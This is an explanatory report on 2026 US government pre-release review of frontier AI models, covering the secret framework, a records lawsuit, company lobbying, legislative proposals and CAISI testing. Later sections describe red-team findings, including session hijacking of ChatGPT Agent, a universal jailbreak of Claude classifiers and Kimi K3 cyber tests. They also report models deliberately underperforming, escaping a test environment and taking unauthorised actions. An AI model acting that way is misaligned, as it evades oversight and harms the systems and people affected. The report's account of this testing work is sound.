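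### The case for secrecy

The order makes the benchmarking process classified but does not require the framework to be either classified or published. The two are easy to confuse because press reports call both "the framework" or "the rules".

| Item | Treatment in the order | Public by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified | No |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Set through the classified process; agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No |
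| Framework document | No instruction to classify or publish | No, apart from press accounts |
| Names of trusted partners | No instruction to classify or publish | No |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmark. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model to fail them and avoid the designation, or to pass them without being generally capable. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from the tasks which attacks worry the NSA most. Publishing the threshold would carry similar risks. Hackers could use a published list of trusted partners to identify organisations that hold a powerful model few others have.

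The administration has said little about why the procedures should be secret too. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons, and Mitchell reported that defenders cited national security and the changing nature of the document. On 3 August, according to Axios, the official explained only that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

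A changing document can still be public, as NIST's drafts are. Secrecy lets officials revise the terms quickly without a public argument over each version, which helps in a field where a new model can make a procedure obsolete within months. It may also make companies more candid about their models' weaknesses. But both benefits come from keeping discussions and test results confidential, which the government could do while publishing the procedure.

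### The case against secrecy

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for small government, to the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. But they argued that the government was gaining early access to very powerful technology, and with it the power to restrict the public's access, so people should be able to see how it used that power. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while considering AI legislation.

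Five Democratic senators had already asked the administration about its process and standards in August. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also wrote that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework", the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

Critics on the right had similar complaints. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's approach. Thierer could not have known how burdensome the framework was without seeing it, which is a reason to publish it.

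The Center for American Progress gave a hypothetical example of abuse. Under undisclosed rules, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Published criteria would not rule out such abuse, but they would let a rejected applicant check the decision against them.

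The critics are right that the government should publish the procedures, because knowing how a company applies, who decides and how long the decision takes would not help anyone pass the benchmark or attack a hospital. Whether to name the partners is a harder question, but the government could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners without naming them.

### Smaller and open-source developers

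Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary program because a company cannot sensibly join without seeing the terms. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in for this reason. The damage to safety may be small for now, since few companies build models at this level and the largest ones attended. But a smaller developer whose next model is unusually good at hacking would have to start without knowing the terms.

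A second worry comes from smaller and open-source developers, who fear that customers will see reviewed models as "government-approved" and prefer them, according to Nolan. A bank choosing between two systems, for example, might pick the reviewed one, although the review has no passing score and the bank cannot see the result. Companies working with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model.

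Exclusion also spares these developers the wait, the security requirements and any restriction on their staff, which could help them catch up with the leading companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration presumably did not intend.

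The exclusion of open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can correct a closed model or switch it off after release, but nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. The framework reportedly also contains a clause against reading it as a restriction on open models after release.

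A voluntary American review would do little about Chinese open models because their developers have no reason to join. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the review was never going to be the right tool for the leading Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. But this does not explain why the framework leaves out American open models. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering including open models later.

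Protect Democracy pointed out that many open-source maintainers also have no visible way to become trusted partners. Banks, hospitals and government agencies run code that small groups of volunteers maintain. If the aim is to fix flaws before attackers find them, some of these volunteers should be among the first to get access.

### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August, three days after the briefing, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It also asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE. The act requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

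The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury did not acknowledge the records request within ten days, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked Protect Democracy to send it another way, according to the organisation's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four and asked the court to order them to process the request quickly. It argued that a normal schedule would make the records useless, because several more models would have gone through the review by the time the records were released.

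In mid-September the Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Protect Democracy gave a copy to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found little in it beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

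The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on a small website that covers AI lawsuits and incidents. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. An index that came with the letter describes them:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
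- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as the record on legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September and totalling 46 pages, which identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government relied partly on the national security exemption and stated that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption applies to properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The agencies may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

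The government also invoked privileges for internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. Courts generally do not let agencies use the privilege for deliberations to hide rules they actually apply, so it matters whether the framework is final, and the White House had called it complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records" and that the agencies involved have no executive privilege. But the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

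The only record offered on legal authority is a draft order. The agencies may have no separate legal analysis of the review, or they may have one that they considered outside the request. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, but such terms may still exist.

### Has the review changed any release?

As of early November 2026, there was no known public announcement of a covered frontier model, and no known public case of a company delaying or altering a model because of a review under the finished framework. The clearest example of government influence on a release came earlier. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. The launch took place the next day, after a delay of 13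 days and more than three weeks before the framework was finished.

Forlini reported that Google also gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. Companies were already cooperating in these cases, so cooperation after 1 August would not by itself show that the framework had any effect.

The 28 messages about trusted partners are the closest thing to evidence of a designation. Bot Mutiny reports that the government used the phrase "a covered model" when describing them, which suggests officials treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI's limited launch and may concern GPT-5.6. The latest is from 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners after the framework was complete.

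The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the office clears them, which would disadvantage a hospital or utility that is not already a customer. The description omits which models the partners received, what the tests found and whether any developer changed a model as a result.

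## How company proposals shape federal frameworks

Companies help write the federal frameworks they may later join. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to design the pre-release review "with AI developers" and gave no other outside group a role in designing it. Some companies had tried to change or stop the order before he signed it. Starting in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed federal laws that would go beyond voluntary review.

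### Routes from a company to a federal text

Public comments are the most open way for companies to shape federal frameworks. When the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI replied that computers used to typically take 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark and now took one or two. Anyone can compare such a comment with the final document, but a match does not prove that the comment influenced it, because several companies often ask for the same thing.

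Companies and outside experts also publish unsolicited proposals. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, suggested in the online journal Lawfare that the government get a period to "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier later pointed out there that Section 3 of Trump's order resembles this proposal. The idea of a short, voluntary review was therefore public before the order, and companies were not its only source.

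Direct talks are harder to track. In June 2026 the White House and Anthropic discussed a common scale for judging how serious a "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) is. Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, adds that the scale could help officials decide when to intervene. The government had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a dispute over a security flaw, and Anthropic was trying to get those restrictions lifted at the time of the talks. Anthropic probably knew more about the flaw than anyone in government, and it also had the most to gain from a lenient scale.

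By early July the talks included more companies and covered more subjects. Officials were negotiating voluntary standards with benchmarks and timelines for new models, and rules on who gets access to them in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

Trade associations let companies present a joint position. Several answered NIST's questions about the Cybersecurity Framework in 2013, and in 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on common safety practices. A joint position is convenient for officials, but it requires the members to agree. A trade association would have struggled to speak for the industry on the 2026 order because some of the leading companies wanted opposite things.

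Finally, a company can write a bill itself or object to someone else's. Anthropic wrote one in 2026 and may have objected to another. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bipartisan bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026), which relayed a report by the news service Punchbowl.

### The May draft and the signed order

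The White House shared a draft of the order with private-sector representatives late on 19 May, two days before Trump was due to sign it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The draft leaked after Trump called off the signing, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full, so readers can compare it with the version in the Federal Register.

The two are almost identical. Apart from small changes in wording, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", there are two differences, both in section 3:

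- The May draft let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. In the signed order the limit is 30 days.
- The May draft told agencies to consult the director of NIST. The signed order has them consult the secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST.

Some companies had wanted a window of about 14 days, according to a CNN report cited in New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). The final figure of 30 days is about four-fifths of the way from 90 to 14. The practical gain is hard to judge, because neither version set a minimum. But a company that wants good relations with the government may feel it should offer the full period, and waiting 90 days to launch gives competitors far more time than waiting 30.

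Some press accounts credit the industry with a bigger victory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the May version as a mandatory 90-day review and says the White House softened its reporting requirements. The leaked draft, which Trump refused to sign, contains no such requirements. It calls the framework voluntary and has the same clause against mandatory licensing, word for word, as the signed order. A still earlier draft may have been stricter.

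Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the tech industry. But he thought the order's opponents had lost overall because Trump signed "practically the same document", which is closer to what the texts show.

### Who objected, and to what

The best-documented objections came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sacks told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory.

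Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places these conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the planned signing. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But accounts of when they spoke differ, and if Musk and Zuckerberg talked to Trump only after he had announced the postponement, those conversations cannot have caused it.

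Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios' sources said the president "just hates regulation", and Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo mentions a more mundane explanation, also from Politico, that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

OpenAI, by contrast, supported the order, according to Semafor, and Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. Both companies had been discussing the plan with the White House before the signing date. Google and Microsoft were less prominent in the dispute, but both were already giving CAISI access to models before release, according to The Next Web. xAI was too, which suggests that Musk, if the reports are accurate, objected to having an order rather than to testing.

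People in the industry also had narrower complaints. One asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities when CISA and NIST normally do that work. The same source asked whether a company that had given a model to the American government for 90 days could still share it with allied governments for their own tests. The signed order kept the Treasury in the lead without giving a reason, and it does not mention allies.

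Trump was under pressure from conservative leaders as well as companies. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had written to him in favour of signing, and wanted more oversight than the draft provided. Trump signed on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement.

### What the companies saw in July

Reports conflict on how far the largest developers helped to write the framework that agencies finished by 1 August.

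Fortune based its report of the late-July edits by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on Politico's reporting. Axios also wrote that the three companies had given the administration feedback before the deadline. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly circulated the draft and that the companies submitted their edits jointly.

On 4 August, a few hours before the White House briefing, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework.

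Both accounts could be true if the three companies had commented on a draft and then waited to see how the agencies had revised it. Schwartz and Palazzolo's article for The Information, *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, fits this explanation because it describes the meeting as a review of the completed version. Alternatively, Semafor's sources may not have known about the July draft. The reports of edits are more specific and come from more outlets, although Fortune's account relies on Politico's and the others may too.

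Neither the government nor the companies have published the edits. The index of the 30 records that the government withheld in October lists the final framework but, judging by its descriptions, no draft with company comments. Such a draft could still exist outside the scope of the records request.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its plan for a federal law on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan's (2026) critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" and that democratic governments should set the rules.

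Under the blueprint, Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

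Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but it would also let Congress weaken the system by underfunding CAISI, without changing the law. OpenAI asks for the funding and would have CAISI take on new duties only as its resources grew.

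CAISI would also certify outside assessors, who would examine developers periodically, not only before a release. One of their priorities would be progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The checks would also cover models that companies use internally.

OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would build on the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, add a federal testing system and then bar states from regulating the same risks. States could still make rules on matters such as child protection and electricity. OpenAI later argued that building on the state laws would make a single national system easier to establish.

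OpenAI was also lobbying for regulation in the states, with the White House's approval, according to people who spoke to Semafor in May. Company practice can thus enter state law first and federal law later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI's plan would have Congress start from those modest laws, although the blueprint calls them a foundation and not an endpoint.

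### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic first published its proposal in June as Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026). It was stricter than OpenAI's plan in the most important respect, because it would let a government agency block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

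Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October. The power to block was still there, but it had become much harder to use. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explained, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that:

- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
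- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met this standard, even though models had escaped their test environment, unless officials could show that something much worse was about to happen.

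The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

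| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The most capable ones; the blueprint gives no figure | Those of frontier developers; the June framework set a threshold based on computing power |
| Who tests them? | CAISI before release, and certified outside assessors periodically | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
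| Who can stop a release? | Only the developer | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What happens to state law? | Congress overrides state laws on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; child-safety and civil-rights laws remain |

The computing threshold in the table comes from a summary of Amodei's proposals by Fudan University.

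Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the department could not set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require evaluators to have a licence.

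Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. The bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place.

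The point about abuse deserves more weight than some critics gave it. The government had already forced Anthropic to switch off two models at short notice, on a disputed legal basis, and had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. Amodei had raised the concern before October. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reported that he asked in June for safeguards against political favouritism. Mowshowitz replied that officials should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. A court that could issue a temporary order within hours and hold a full hearing soon after would address much of both concerns.

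But fear of abuse does not explain why the draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Licensing them would give officials little power over a particular model and would make the audits more reliable. This part of the draft looks more like an attempt to reduce the cost of compliance, or possibly an oversight, since Cimino said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

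The draft also fits poorly with the company's earlier position on state law. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep state rules unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework, according to Quartz (2026). The October draft would override several state rules in exchange for something weaker than that framework. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

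Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The draft was weaker, however, on the power to stop a model.

### Expertise or capture

Critics describe such arrangements as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its own rules that they serve the industry rather than the public.

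Officials need the companies because developers know how long it takes to test a new model properly and when the model has stopped changing enough for the results to be useful. A rule written without that knowledge could require a test at a time when the results would be useless. A voluntary scheme also depends on companies agreeing to take part. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all declined the federal review, it would examine very little of importance, so the agencies had good reason to show them a draft. The companies also had reason to cooperate, because after the shutdown of Fable they needed to "keep the government happy", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

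Regulatory capture can happen without bad intentions on either side, because officials who hear mainly from three companies will tend to see the problem as those companies do. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that keeping the August framework secret also favours the big developers that have seen it.

Under both readings, companies would ask for changes and get some of them, so a list of successful requests does little to show which reading is right. The content of the requests is more useful. If companies are mainly sharing knowledge, their edits should make tests more accurate or less wasteful, and independent testers should mostly agree with those edits. If companies are mainly protecting themselves, their edits should remove costs and risks that fall on them, or add requirements that smaller rivals find harder to meet. It would also help to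 know whether officials ever refused a request that all the large developers shared.

For the order, part of this comparison is possible.

| Request or complaint | Who made it | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the order | Sacks and, by press accounts, Musk and Zuckerberg | Trump signed it after a 12-day delay |
| Cut the window to about 14 days | Some companies | Up to 30 days instead of 90 |
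| Prevent a slide into mandatory review | Sacks | The same clause as in the May draft |
| Explain or reduce the Treasury's role | An industry source | The Treasury still leads; the secretary of Commerce joins the officials to be consulted |

On this evidence, the lobbying in May gained a delay and a shorter window. The shorter window fits both readings best, because a company could honestly believe that a cyber test needs less than 90 days and would benefit from a shorter wait in any case. Outsiders cannot say whether 30 days is enough because they don't know how long the classified benchmark takes to run.

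The comparison can only show what changed after the May draft. That draft already lacked a passing score, a penalty and any duty to take part, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the White House before it leaked. The companies may have influenced those choices, or Trump's dislike of regulation may be enough to explain them. Earlier drafts would help settle the question.

The August framework is even harder to assess because outsiders do not know which terms the companies asked for, and the terms described in press accounts do not consistently favor the companies. Late submission suits a developer with a launch date, but the limit on employees' access is a burden that a company acting only in its own interest would have tried to remove. The exclusion of open models could help either the closed developers or their open rivals.

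OpenAI's and Anthropic's legislative proposals also offer evidence both for and against regulatory capture. Both companies asked for duties that would cost them money, which counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. But large developers can afford evaluations more easily than a company approaching the frontier for the first time. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This restriction is sensible for security, and it would favour companies that already work with government testers.

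Disclosure can expose a draft's flaws. Within four days of Politico publishing Anthropic's leaked draft, critics had found its weak points and the company had promised to rewrite part of it. The edits to the August framework had no such scrutiny. If they were harmless or helpful, the three companies could clear up much of the suspicion by publishing them.

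## Government testing under agreements with individual companies

Several of the companies that lobbied over the 2026 order were already letting the government test their models under agreements with CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can find and report flaws, but the company decides what to fix and when to release the model.

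### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The memoranda provided for access to major new models and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

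The agreements outlasted Biden's executive order. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the total to five companies, which did not include Meta.

NIST did not list what had changed in the older agreements, but the language of its announcements did change. The 2024 announcement was about safety research "across a range of risk areas", while the 2026 one was about national security and "the state of international AI competition". The tests may have changed less, since CAISI was already concentrating on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons when it worked with OpenAI in 2025.

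### How a test works

The company first gives the evaluators access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing one would measure its refusals as much as its abilities. Testing the unprotected version shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The evaluators also need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

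Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company supplied:

- versions of its models with no safeguards, with some and with all of them;
- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet put into use;
- documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and exactly what its rules prohibited;
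- live scores from its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content.

The scores let testers see how close each attempt came to succeeding, whereas an ordinary attacker would see only whether it worked. This speeds up testing but makes the results harder to interpret, because most criminals may be unable to find the weaknesses that experts find with inside information.

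CAISI staff do much of the testing. Specialists from other agencies may join, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators could presumably use secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. This testing is separate from the NSA's classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

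Both sides have secrets to protect, such as the company's model weights and the government's test questions. Privacy-preserving evaluation could in principle let an agency run a test without either side revealing its secrets. CAISI has signed an agreement to research such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation between organisations (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

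After the test, the company receives reports of any flaws and suggestions for fixing them. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. In its announcements, it mentions no passing score or power to hold back a release.

### ChatGPT Agent and Claude in 2025

CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent led to a quick repair. OpenAI released the product, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, in July 2025. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

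CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block any attack. On further analysis, it found that combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The case shows the value of a team that knows both AI and conventional computer security. Someone who tested only the model would probably have missed the flaws in the surrounding software, and a conventional tester might have dismissed them as harmless. The case also shows the value of continuing to test after launch. Early access helped, but CAISI found the flaws in a product that people were already using.

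From May 2025, UK AISI tried to get round the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its staff met OpenAI's about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers or correct how it enforced its policies. By the end, developing a method that defeated the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have spotted and banned a real attacker.

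Anthropic made a larger change after CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of dangerous request. The company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. This was probably more useful than any single repair, because a redesign can also stop related attacks that nobody has found yet. Anthropic does not separate the two institutes' findings, so it is unclear how much CAISI contributed.

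These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) supports them in general terms. It credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in 2026

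In June 2026, CAISI tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 during the dispute over export controls. The government had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers, not CAISI, had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time in the company's own measurements. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

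CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The post does not say how many attacks CAISI tried or how many succeeded, so this verdict is weak evidence about the safeguards. The verdict is also odd because it covers the old safeguards. If Anthropic reported it accurately, CAISI's tests gave the government little reason to keep the model offline. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws.

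CAISI published far more detail about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI needed no agreement to test it because Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model's cyber capabilities and published joint results on 23 July, giving defenders a few days' warning before the planned release. CAISI (2026) describes two main tests.

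The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most cyber-capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

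The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

The network had no active defenders, did not penalise moves that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access. For the comparison with American models, CAISI disabled those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them switched on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the American models' lead may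 therefore be much smaller than in these tests, or may not exist.

### Money, access and time

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). It also lacks stable leadership. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

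Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Neither outcome is visible yet, but the arrangement would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a missing report had been suppressed or never written.

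To help fill the resource gap, Anthropic promised in June to give the government computing power for tests and research, and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. This would let CAISI do more, but also make CAISI more dependent on a company whose models it judges.

CAISI also needs companies' consent to test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, a year after praising the institute's work on the company's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that the institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time. An American developer could also withhold a model from CAISI, although it would risk annoying its own government.

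Time is another constraint. In its announcements, NIST does not promise evaluators a minimum period with a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both found ongoing work more productive than one-off tests before launch. For example, CAISI's first conclusion about the ChatGPT Agent flaws was wrong, and only further work corrected it. CAISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release and called the results preliminary.

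### Models that hold back, and tests that go wrong

A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in normal use, or perform worse to hide what it can do. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when testers tell them to, though this doesn't show that they do so unprompted. Still, because models can do this, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

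More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they also give it more opportunity to cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, after it had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. According to CyberScoop, the institute accepted that its choices had contributed "to some degree", but said the agents went further than it had anticipated. CAISI also disables safeguards in its cyber tests, so it has to contain the models well enough to prevent similar accidents, which is hard to do on $10 million a year.

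### Results the public cannot see

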